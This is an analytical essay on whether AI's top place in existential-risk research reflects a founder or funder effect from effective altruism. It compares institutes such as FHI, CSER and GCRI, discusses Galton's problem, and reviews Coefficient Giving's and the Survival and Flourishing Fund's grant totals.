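# Do existential-risk institutes outside effective altruism also put AI first?

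## Existential-risk research and the groups that do it

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and how to make them less likely. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of institutes do much of the work, and several of them receive money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of resources. Critics say that AI dominates the field because of who founded it and who pays for it.

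Groups that did not come out of effective altruism offer a check on that charge. If they survey the same dangers and also put AI first, their agreement supports the priority, but if only effective altruism's own institutions do so, the priority looks more like something those institutions inherited. A group can put AI first in its ranking, by judging AI the most likely or most serious danger, or in its portfolio, by devoting most of its staff and money to AI.

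### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how severely (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a conventional world war, moderate global warming and a decade-long Nazi-style regime as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, and he thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would also fall short of an existential risk. The definition does include some outcomes that humanity survives, if it never recovers its prospects.

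Other researchers have since defined existential risk differently. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, describes a 2015 proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord to count as an existential catastrophe any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

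Global catastrophic risk is the broader term. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global catastrophic risks*, used it for anything that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. According to the book's companion website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would not qualify and one that killed 10 million would, but the editors saw no need yet for an exact cut-off in between. Other researchers set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute uses the term for something more severe. Its director, Baum (2015), told effective altruists that the institute studies catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to how severe a disaster must be for its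 staff to study it, and the choice of definition can change which danger ranks highest.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its basic argument is that most people who will ever live may live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. The rationalist community is the network that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, and its members have worried about AI since the 2000s.

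Effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community overlap but are distinct. An effective altruist can reject longtermism and give only to malaria prevention, and the movement itself started with global poverty before taking up factory farming and the far future. A longtermist doesn't have to belong to either community. The rationalists were concerned with AI before effective altruism became an organised movement, which Beard and Torres date to the years after 2009. Still, the three share many people and texts. Beard and Torres list *Overcoming Bias*, which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson started in 2006, among the blogs closely associated with effective altruism, and they think Bostrom's 2002 warning about superintelligent machines echoes Yudkowsky. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Existential Risk* takes its definition from Bostrom.

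### The institutes and two of their funders

Four research and advocacy groups come up again and again in the argument about AI's place in the field.

| Group | Start | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | University of Oxford, under Nick Bostrom; closed in April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | United States; a think tank of the risk researchers Seth Baum and Tony Barrett |
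| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | United States; a nonprofit that also makes grants |

FHI no longer exists. According to its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts.

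Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said it wanted to help more funders increase their impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It says it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. The other funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has supported GCRI, among others.

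### Beard and Torres's three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. They use "wave" to mean something like a scientific paradigm, a set of definitions, values, classifications and methods shared by a body of work. The waves do not replace one another, and Beard and Torres say they are not social groups, since many scholars have worked in more than one without feeling that they had changed their minds.

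Scientists were worrying about human extinction well before any of this. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, follow the concern back to veterans of the Manhattan Project, who started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and on through the Pugwash disarmament conferences, the environmental movement and the nuclear-winter studies of the 1980s. Nuclear weapons and environmental damage were the main subjects. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees set newer dangers beside them, AI included, in his book *Our Final Century*, and gave civilisation about even odds of lasting the century. (Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value, though they grant that it drew attention.)

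The transhumanist wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper. It drew on transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and on total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that most increases the sum of well-being. For a total utilitarian, creating additional happy people counts as a gain. For anyone who accepts both ideas, an enormous amount is at stake in the future. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could hold 10²³ biological humans per century, and far more if simulated minds count. On that view, a disaster from which humanity recovers matters much less than one that permanently prevents such a future. The technologies that might make this future possible are also among those most able to prevent it, so researchers in this wave concentrated on a short list of technological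 dangers. They took each danger separately, traced the path from its cause to the catastrophe and looked for a step they could block.

Existential-risk research included AI from the start but did not rank it first. Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly end in rough order of probability, and he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order only as a starting point for discussion.

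The effective altruist wave brought in many more people and much more money. Its members dropped the commitment to transhumanism but kept the aim of creating as much value as possible. They chose causes by how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Beard and Torres say this reasoning led many longtermists to AI safety, though they did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. Many people already worked on nuclear security and climate change, so extra effort seemed to achieve more on AI. This complicates the comparison between groups, because a donor can spend mostly on AI while thinking another danger is more probable.

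Beard and Torres write that effective altruist resources supported FHI and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and helped to found CSER and FLI. They also guess, without a count, that longtermist effective altruists make up a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps a clear majority.

The third wave, which might be called the systems wave, drew its ideas from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers doubt that catastrophes can be neatly sorted by cause. Disaster scholars distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability to it and from the exposure that connects the two. In a volcanic supereruption, the eruption is the hazard, the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability, and the worldwide loss of sunlight is the exposure. On this view, a modest shock can do existential damage to a fragile enough society, and a researcher who studies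 only hazards will miss that risk.

Some of this work directly criticises research priorities. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" risks, such as AI and asteroid impacts, from "unsexy" ones, such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. Sexy risks arrive suddenly, belong to an identifiable discipline and appeal to people's pride in human ingenuity. Few researchers take on the unsexy ones, because they build up slowly and spread across many fields. The systems wave revived interest in climate change and biodiversity loss while continuing to study AI. Earlier work had mostly asked how to control a superintelligence, but researchers in the systems wave paid more attention to what increasingly capable AI systems might do in society over the medium term, including through malicious use.

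### Where CSER and GCRI fit

CSER's funding places it in the effective altruist wave, but some of its best-known work belongs to the systems wave. Beard and Torres's main example of a systems classification is a 2018 paper by Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER, whose authors included an ecologist, a conservation biologist, a disaster lawyer and Rees. AI has no special place in a scheme like theirs, which describes a global catastrophe as a combination of a damaged critical system (such as the food supply), a mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it.

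GCRI is just as hard to classify. Beard and Torres treat a 2014 paper by Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh as an early example of systems thinking, because it combined existential-risk research with the "planetary boundaries" framework, environmental scientists' attempt to define how far humanity can safely disturb the Earth. Yet Beard and Bronson list GCRI alongside FHI, FLI and CSER, and say that many of these centres grew out of the belief that humanity needs transformative technologies to reach a safer future and must learn to develop them safely. That belief is very close to the starting point of the transhumanist wave. Baum has been publishing on AI since 2011, and has also written papers on nuclear war, asteroids, food supply and climate change, according to the list of work on his website (Baum 2026).

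Beard and Torres are not neutral observers. Beard works at CSER, both place themselves in the systems wave, and Torres has published an essay against longtermism. Their history, in which the field moves on from effective altruism towards the sort of work CSER does, therefore deserves some caution. Their statement that effective altruist resources helped to found CSER deserves less caution, because it does not make the centre look independent. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, gives a slightly different version, crediting the growth of the field's institutes to "committed funders" without naming effective altruism, and adds that other scholars understand the history differently.

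### Degrees of "outside"

Of the four, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has about the best claim to have started outside effective altruism. By its own account, Baum and Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. But GCRI has since developed ties to effective altruism. It had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site. GCRI also influenced effective altruism. When GiveWell first looked into global catastrophic risk as a cause, it relied mainly on conversations with Baum and with Carl Shulman of FHI.

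CSER's ties are different. Rees wrote the foreword to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, four years before CSER began. CSER's website also has a page on Baum, *Seth Baum*, which lists a paper by Beard and two colleagues replying to his work among its related resources. These researchers read one another's work and disagree in print, which is healthy, but it also means they rarely reach a view without knowing what the others think.

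FHI was less purely an effective altruist body than the critics' charge might suggest. According to Surf Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article, it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and employed Ord, a founder of the movement, but its largest funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. FHI also opened several years before effective altruism took shape, so at least some of the influence must have run from the institute to the movement.

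Even the *Bulletin*, which was founded long before effective altruism existed, now has links to this network. Rachel Bronson wrote her history of existential risk with Beard while she was the magazine's director, and CSER researchers endorsed its 2020 decision to set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before. Those links are recent and seem minor compared with the magazine's six decades of separate work on nuclear weapons. CSER and GCRI have had contact with effective altruists for most of their existence, so if either agrees with FHI about AI, that agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

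## What a founder effect is and how to test for one

How much weaker depends on why AI became a priority. The fullest critical answer is in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They wrote it as insiders, while Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER.

### The charge against the founders

They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the transhumanism and total utilitarianism of Bostrom's early papers with strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the long-run future. Together, these three beliefs imply that any lasting failure to reach a technologically advanced future is an existential catastrophe. That includes a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress, as well as extinction in a nuclear war.

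The charge has three premises: this approach founded the field, wealthy donors share it, and it shapes which risks researchers put first.

Cremer and Kemp offer the most evidence for the premise about the founding. By May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the 2018 paper had only had three years to collect citations. They think the field's best-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, share the same outlook. They describe this outlook as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to match in every respect. This is normal in intellectual history, but it makes the premise hard to test, because an author can reject transhumanism and still count as a techno-utopian. They also rely partly on Beard and Torres for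 the history, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

Bostrom ranked superintelligence only fourth in 2002, which complicates the charge that AI later came first because of a founder effect. If the founders' influence does explain the later ranking, it must have worked through their values and methods, or through other early figures such as Yudkowsky.

The premise about donors has less support. Cremer and Kemp say only that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", and they cite as an example a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. They also list large gifts from technology billionaires. The list shows where the field's money comes from, but not that the donors hold all three beliefs or that their gifts changed anyone's research. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), which republished the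 argument as a book chapter, keeps the same cautious wording about donors and the same example.

AI becomes relevant at the step from values to priorities. To show that a danger could be existential, a researcher has to describe how it would cause a catastrophe. For a well-studied danger such as climate change, data limit which scenarios are plausible. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can yet rule out the ways one might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think this gives speculative dangers an unfair advantage, and that a field searching for the one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They note that Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, even though he calls the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

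One objection is that a danger nobody can rule out should be taken seriously, and a researcher who assigns it a higher probability than a well-understood danger may be reasoning correctly. Cremer and Kemp would answer that where evidence is thin, researchers fill the gap with their own preferences and imagination, so the ranking partly depends on who made it. Both points can be true, so even though a speculative danger can deserve first place, there is reason to check whether people with other preferences would put it there.

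Cremer and Kemp also think the founders' values affect which remedies researchers consider. Existential-risk researchers were often willing to recommend stopping dangerous biological experiments, but for AI they preferred research into making it safe. Cremer and Kemp suggest two explanations. Researchers may have thought a ban was more feasible in biology, or they may have wanted advanced AI to exist because, unlike experiments on viruses, it is central to the techno-utopian future. The contrast has weakened since 2021. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

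### Fear of losing money

Cremer described how donors might influence research without giving instructions. In a public post accompanying the paper, she wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and her co-author that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said some of them tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending donors. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and she and her co-author considered publishing it anonymously. She said she didn't know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

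If her account is accurate, some researchers expected donors to punish criticism. That expectation can change research by itself, because a scholar who fears losing a grant may drop a project before any donor hears of it. Her account doesn't establish that a donor ever withheld money for this reason. The fear she describes concerned attacks on prominent people and their framework, so a researcher who merely preferred to study volcanoes rather than AI might have had nothing to fear. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied publicly that he was sorry to hear of the episode and would be glad to fund critical work. Because his offer followed a public complaint, it is weak evidence of how donors behaved before, but it does count against the idea that they were uniformly hostile.

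The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world, suggested a broader version of the same mechanism in a 2024 blog post. Few interest groups form around dangers that seem decades away, because the benefits of preventing them are spread thinly across everyone. With so few funders, each one has an outsized influence on policy and on what the public hears. Scholars who want to work on such dangers then gravitate to the rich and hesitate to contradict them. Drezner offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it. He complains about both longtermists, who want to guard against dangerous AI, and "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI faster, and both groups have wealthy supporters. His argument is therefore a reason to expect that donors matter in this field, but we can't use it to predict which risk they will favour.

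### The reply that moral communities specialise

One reader of the paper questioned whether an unrepresentative field is a problem. People disagree about morality, and each moral outlook probably does best, by its own standards, if its adherents concentrate on what they care about most. Total utilitarians and longtermists care unusually strongly about human extinction, so they crowd into a small field that most people ignore, while people with other values run nearly everything else. On this account, the field's narrow membership results from a kind of trade that benefits every side.

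Another commenter pointed out that the trade only works while each community's choices mostly affect its own area. If longtermists persuaded governments to adopt worldwide surveillance to prevent extinction, everyone else would have to live under it. The first reader answered that dominating a small research field isn't the same as dominating policy, since democracies consult many interests before they act. That answer is stronger for public legislation than for scholars' private advice to ministers, which is what worries Cremer and Kemp. They mention a British think tank that passes the views of prominent existential-risk scholars to the government.

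Specialisation is a good reason for longtermists to be over-represented among people who study extinction, but it settles less than it seems to about whether AI should come first. The probability that AI will cause extinction is a matter of fact, and utilitarians have no special authority to judge it. If people with other values looked at the same evidence and reached a much lower figure, the benefits of specialising wouldn't explain the difference.

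### Founder effects in biology and in organisations

The idea of a founder effect comes from population genetics. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Founder effect (or principle)* credits it to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who proposed it in 1942. The effect occurs when a few animals, or even one pregnant female, become cut off from the rest of their species and start a new population. They bring only a subset of the ancestral population's genetic variation, and because they are so few, chance can dramatically change how common each gene is, according to Washington University's *Founder Events and Speciation*. Mayr thought this could explain the uniformity of even rather large populations, particularly isolated ones, according to a passage from his 1942 book that AZ Quotes reproduces.

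The South Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha is a human example. A small group of British colonists settled there around 1814, and one of them apparently carried a rare gene for retinitis pigmentosa, which causes progressive blindness. Of 232 islanders tested in 1961, four had the disease, or 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 people worldwide. The gene is common there because a founder happened to have it and few newcomers arrived to dilute it, not because life on the island favours it.

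A research field could inherit a priority in a similar way, but ideas don't pass down as automatically as genes do. Researchers can change their minds or leave, and newcomers choose a field partly because they already share its interests. So a founder effect in an institute needs an explanation of why the founders' priorities last.

Sociologists who study organisations call the equivalent process imprinting. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on the features of the period in which they start, because founders build with the resources and ideas available to them, and that many keep those features for decades. He suggested that the original design may still be the most efficient, that traditions and vested interests may protect it, or that the organisation may face so little competition that it never has to find a better one. If institutes still put AI first because it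 remains the best choice, their founders were right early. There is a founder effect in the critics' sense only if tradition, vested interest or a lack of competition keeps AI first, meaning that the first members' influence has lasted beyond what current evidence would produce.

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave imprinting a more exact definition in 2013. During a short period when it is unusually open to influence, an organisation acquires features that reflect its surroundings, and it keeps them even after those surroundings change considerably. This last condition makes the idea testable, because an institute keeping its priorities while nothing else changes is weak evidence of an imprint. An imprint can also last while its purpose changes. An institute that started out worrying about how to control a superintelligence might now work on AI regulation, and anyone who counts both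 as "AI" would miss the change.

It is still hard to say what "current evidence would produce", because people disagree about the evidence. Groups with other founders offer a way around this, since their conclusions can serve as a proxy for what researchers would have concluded without these particular founders.

### Four explanations and what they predict

If most of the work in a sample of institutes is about AI, a founder effect is one possible explanation. Another is a funder effect, in which donors steer the field by choosing which groups to support or by changing what those groups do. A third is convergence, in which groups with separate origins reach the same priority because they respond to the same evidence or arguments. A fourth is division of labour, in which groups work on different risks because others already cover the rest, even if they agree about which risk is largest.

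These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Portfolios by origin | Timing relative to grants | Response to AI progress since 2023 | Use of unrestricted money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder effect | Groups with founders from the effective altruist and rationalist network favour AI; other groups don't | AI work begins with the founders, before any large grant | Little change in either kind of group | Network groups go on spending it on AI; others don't |
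| Funder effect | Portfolios follow each group's present donors, whatever its origin | AI work grows after AI grants arrive and shrinks when they end | AI work grows where donors pay for it | Staff move towards other risks |
| Convergence | Groups of every origin move towards AI | AI work grows with or without grants | AI work grows everywhere, including in groups with no ties to the network | Groups of every origin spend more of it on AI |
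| Division of labour | Portfolios differ even among groups with the same origin | Groups move into areas that other funders leave empty | Some groups leave AI to the newcomers | Groups spend it on whatever others neglect |

Real cases will be messier than the table. A donor who finds a group already working on AI and helps it double in size changes the field without changing the group's beliefs. Within the group, the AI work came before the grant, just as it would under a founder effect. The donor's influence shows up only in the field as a whole, where AI groups grow and groups with other interests stay small or shut down. Detecting it would require studying the groups that never got money, many of which have left few traces.

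The years since 2023 are useful because AI systems improved rapidly and publicly, so the evidence changed for every group at about the same time. But donors saw this too, so if an institute with AI donors did more AI work after 2023, either its staff or its donors may have been responding to the news. Groups that depend on other funding are more informative, because a move towards AI among them would be hard to explain by a funder effect.

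How a group spends unrestricted money should reveal its own preferences most clearly when it has no reason to please the donor. Cremer's account suggests that a director who hopes to renew a grant next year may spend it the way the donor would like, even with no conditions attached. An endowment, or a grant from a public research council with no interest in AI risk, would therefore be a better test than a general gift from a donor known to care about AI.

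Several of these explanations may be true together. Baum and Shulman, researchers from the first institutes, helped through early conversations with GiveWell to form the views of what became the field's largest donor. If that donor later steered other groups towards AI, the founders' influence would have reached those groups through its grants, making it both a founder effect and a funder effect.

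### What a group studies and what it thinks is most dangerous

The table shows research portfolios, which don't establish what the researchers believe. Volcanologists who study supereruptions do no AI work, yet every one of them might think AI is the greater danger. They study volcanoes because that is their expertise. To find out whether they agree with FHI, one would have to ask them to rank the risks.

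The reverse mistake is to infer from a funder's budget how it ranks the dangers. Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics by December 2021. That doesn't mean its staff thought AI was twice as dangerous, because effective altruists also weigh how neglected and tractable a cause is.

A portfolio can also look different depending on what one counts. An institute might have six climate researchers who spend years building models and four AI researchers who write short philosophical papers. It would put climate first by staff, but might put AI first by publications. Rankings have a similar weakness, because two groups that agree on all the facts can still publish different lists if they define the risk differently.

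The charge against the founders concerns both how groups rank dangers and what they work on. If the founders passed on a belief that AI is the greatest danger, it should show up in rankings. Any skills, contacts and research questions they passed on would show up in portfolios, and that effect could persist even among staff who no longer share the belief. If a group ranks AI first but works on something else, that suggests division of labour. A group that works on AI but ranks another danger higher may be following its donors, or it may have found that it can do the most good on AI. Its own account of the choice would help show which.

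### Galton's problem

Groups compared by origin may not be independent cases, a problem anthropologists have known about since 1888. That year Edward Tylor presented a study of 350 cultures to the Royal Anthropological Institute. He had found associations between societies' marriage institutions and their complexity, which he interpreted as signs of a general sequence through which societies evolve. Francis Galton objected that two societies might have the same marriage customs because one borrowed them from the other, or because both inherited them from a common ancestor. In either case, Tylor was counting one event twice. Raoul Naroll later called this Galton's problem.

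Both kinds of double counting can occur with existential-risk institutes. They share founders, donors and early texts, as in common descent, and their researchers read and review one another's work, as in borrowing. Six related institutes that all put AI first therefore can't count as six independent confirmations.

Anthropologists have tried to reduce the problem by sampling more carefully. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 clusters of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White used these to build a sample of 186 relatively independent societies. Neighbouring societies in the sample still resembled one another, in groups of three to ten. A crude rule of thumb divides the sample size by the square root of the group size, which makes the 186 societies equivalent to between 58 and 107 independent ones. Existential-risk research has far fewer than 200 clusters,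 so keeping only one institute from each would leave very few cases.

Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating how much information remains in a set of related cases. Suppose that n institutes each give a verdict, that all the verdicts are equally prone to error, and that any two of them have a correlation of r. If r is 0, the verdicts are independent, and averaging n of them divides the variance of a single verdict (a measure of its typical error) by n. If r is above 0, some of the errors are shared and don't cancel out, so the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise average is therefore:

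effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Take six institutes with a correlation of 0.6. The denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.6, or 4, so the six count as 1.5.

Suppose an institute is three times as likely to put AI first if the hypothesis that AI is the largest risk is true as it would be if it were false. These ratios multiply when institutes are independent, so six independent institutes that all put AI first would favour that hypothesis by 3^6, or 729 to 1. If the effective number of independent institutes is 1.5, the ratio is 3^1.5, or about 5 to 1.

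| Correlation between verdicts | Six institutes count as | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 729 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 27 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | about 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

These numbers are invented and show only how quickly shared ancestry can weaken the evidence. Using the formula this way is also a heuristic. Statisticians derived it for the precision of averages, and putting the effective number into the exponent is an extra step. That step is exactly right only in special cases, such as when every institute reports the same numerical estimate and the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. Yes-or-no verdicts from real institutes may not behave this way. A single value of r is also unrealistic, because some pairs of institutes have much more in common than others.

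The r in the formula should cover only the agreement that would remain if the truth were held fixed, because the institutes share assumptions or mistakes. Two good thermometers in the same room agree because both respond to the temperature, and that agreement is no reason to discount their readings. We can't observe r directly, so any estimate of it depends on a judgement about how much founders, donors and texts influence what people conclude.

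Under this formula, one verdict from an institute with truly separate origins can matter more than dozens of further verdicts from inside the network. With a correlation of 0.6, increasing the number of related institutes from six to a hundred raises the effective number only from 1.5 to about 1.7, and the odds from about 5 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Adding just one independent institute to the six would triple the odds to about 16 to 1 if it also put AI first. If that institute instead ranked AI low, and its verdict counted 3 to 1 in the other direction, the odds would fall below 2 to 1.

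### When a belief's origin counts against it

Even conclusive proof of a founder effect wouldn't show that AI is a minor risk. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence they found for it. Cremer and Kemp avoid the fallacy by writing that the techno-utopian approach's unpopularity doesn't show whether its philosophical foundations are right or wrong. They object instead to relying on a single unrepresentative outlook when so much is uncertain.

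Still, the origin of a belief can remove a reason for holding it. If a thermometer's needle is stuck at 20 degrees, the temperature may well be 20 degrees, but the reading is no evidence of that, because the needle would point there whatever the temperature. A belief has the same defect if the person would have held it whether or not it was true. In terms of the earlier example, such a verdict favours the hypothesis by 1 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. If an institute only ever hired people who already put AI first, a vote among its staff would reflect that hiring and give us no further reason to put AI first.

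A founder effect matters most to readers who take the institute's word for it. Those who can follow the argument for AI risk and check its premises don't need to care who wrote it. But few readers can check everything, and founders can influence which arguments get made as well as what the institute concludes. If a hundred people spend their careers looking for ways AI might cause extinction and two look for reasons it wouldn't, most published arguments will support the risk even if every paper is sound.

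A climate scientist who thinks climate change is the greatest danger, or a disarmament campaigner who thinks nuclear war is, may also have acquired that view along with the career. A judgment formed outside effective altruism is more independent of FHI's, but it can still be biased.

Founders who held a belief before they started an institute may still have been responding to evidence. They may have started the institute because they had noticed a real danger early. The test is whether they would have changed their minds if the evidence had gone the other way. We can't learn this from the recent record of groups that put AI first from the beginning, because AI has progressed quickly since 2023, and both a stubborn group and a responsive one would have kept it at the top. Groups that started with other priorities are more revealing, because the same progress gave them a reason to move AI up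 their lists, which they could act on or ignore.

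## What effective altruist and rationalist donors fund

We need to know what the effective altruist network funds to judge whether an outside group resembles it. The network's largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute give less, but the people behind them also helped start or support other institutes in the comparison.

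### Coefficient Giving's grants by risk

Coefficient Giving directs much of its money to causes unrelated to existential risk. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025. The successes he is proudest of include a malaria vaccine, campaigns for more housing in American cities and better conditions for farm animals.

Coefficient sorts its grants for preventing catastrophes into AI, biosecurity and a third category for work that fits neither. Cremer and Kemp calculated totals for all three from its database on 1 December 2021. Coefficient has since published newer totals in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* and *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*.

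| Category | Total by December 2021 | Latest published total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $196 million | over $450 million (May 2025) |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million | over $260 million (June 2026) |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $37 million | over $400 million (April 2026) |

AI's share almost certainly did not fall, even though these totals show a drop from 59% to 41%. The latest AI total leaves out most of what Coefficient spent on AI in 2025, its biggest year so far. The third category now covers fellowships, career support and efforts to strengthen the effective altruism movement, which the $37 million probably left out. Its staff also say they focus mainly on AI and biotechnology, so very little of that $400 million is likely to have gone to volcanoes or asteroids.

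A rough calculation gives a more current figure for AI. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, which describes the present AI fund, lists more than 570 grants but no dollar total. By May 2025 the AI programme had made about 320 grants, averaging $1.4 million each. If the 250 or so since then were just as large, the total would now be around $800 million. If they averaged just under $0.8 million, as Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety did in 2025, it would be around $650 million. On either assumption AI has received about two and a half to three times as much as biosecurity, compared with twice as much in 2021. (This supposes that Coefficient didn't move many older grants into the AI fund when it reorganised.)

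The AI fund pays for technical research on making AI systems controllable, work on law and policy, and training for new researchers. Some of this work is only loosely connected to human extinction. Cremer and Kemp warned that not all the AI grants they counted concerned existential risk, and they noted a $55 million gift that established the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy classed that gift as AI, and the gift made up more than a quarter of the AI total in 2021. Grants classed as AI can also fund work on other dangers. A list of grants in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* shows, under AI, $2.32 million for Global Shield, a group that urges governments to prepare for global catastrophes in general.

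The biosecurity category covers masks and respirators for essential workers, genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs, ultraviolet light to disinfect shared rooms, and rules to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Coefficient focuses on engineered diseases, which it thinks could be worse than natural ones.

Spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 60% of what Coefficient has given to biosecurity since 2015. Berger attributes the increase mainly to better opportunities. He writes that more capable models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, and that by early 2025 the field was short of money and people rather than ideas. He also says Coefficient has historically tried to divide its budget so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another. Under that rule, better AI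 projects are enough to raise AI's share of the budget.

Estimates of Coefficient's total AI spending in 2025 are much less certain. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, puts it at $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the AI safety money listed for that year. This includes grants from the cross-cutting fund, some of which had little to do with AI, but leaves out unpublished spending. In the discussion of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), one participant thought Coefficient's public database might lack as much as half of its spending on catastrophic risks that year. The digest's forecast for AI safety in 2026 is $1 billion, though Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

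Coefficient also helps create the groups it supports. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer project by students connected with Stanford, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. More recently, Coefficient's grantmakers published a list of projects they wanted someone to start, and advertised for founders. In cases like these, a founder effect is hard to tell apart from a funder effect, because the donor helps decide which organisations exist.

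### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 and distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, so his concern comes directly from the rationalist community. He later co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and his fund has supported GCRI.

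The fund awards most of its grants through a procedure it calls the S-process. It chooses a panel of recommenders, who each read the applications and estimate how valuable further money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. Software then simulates how each recommender would divide a budget, giving every dollar to the applicant for whom it would do the most good by that recommender's estimates. The recommenders compare the results, argue and revise their estimates, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each of them. Several people can therefore influence the details, but Tallinn makes the final decision about his own money.

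Most of the fund's grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its 2025 giving at about $35 million across 89 grants, an average of roughly $390,000. The fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

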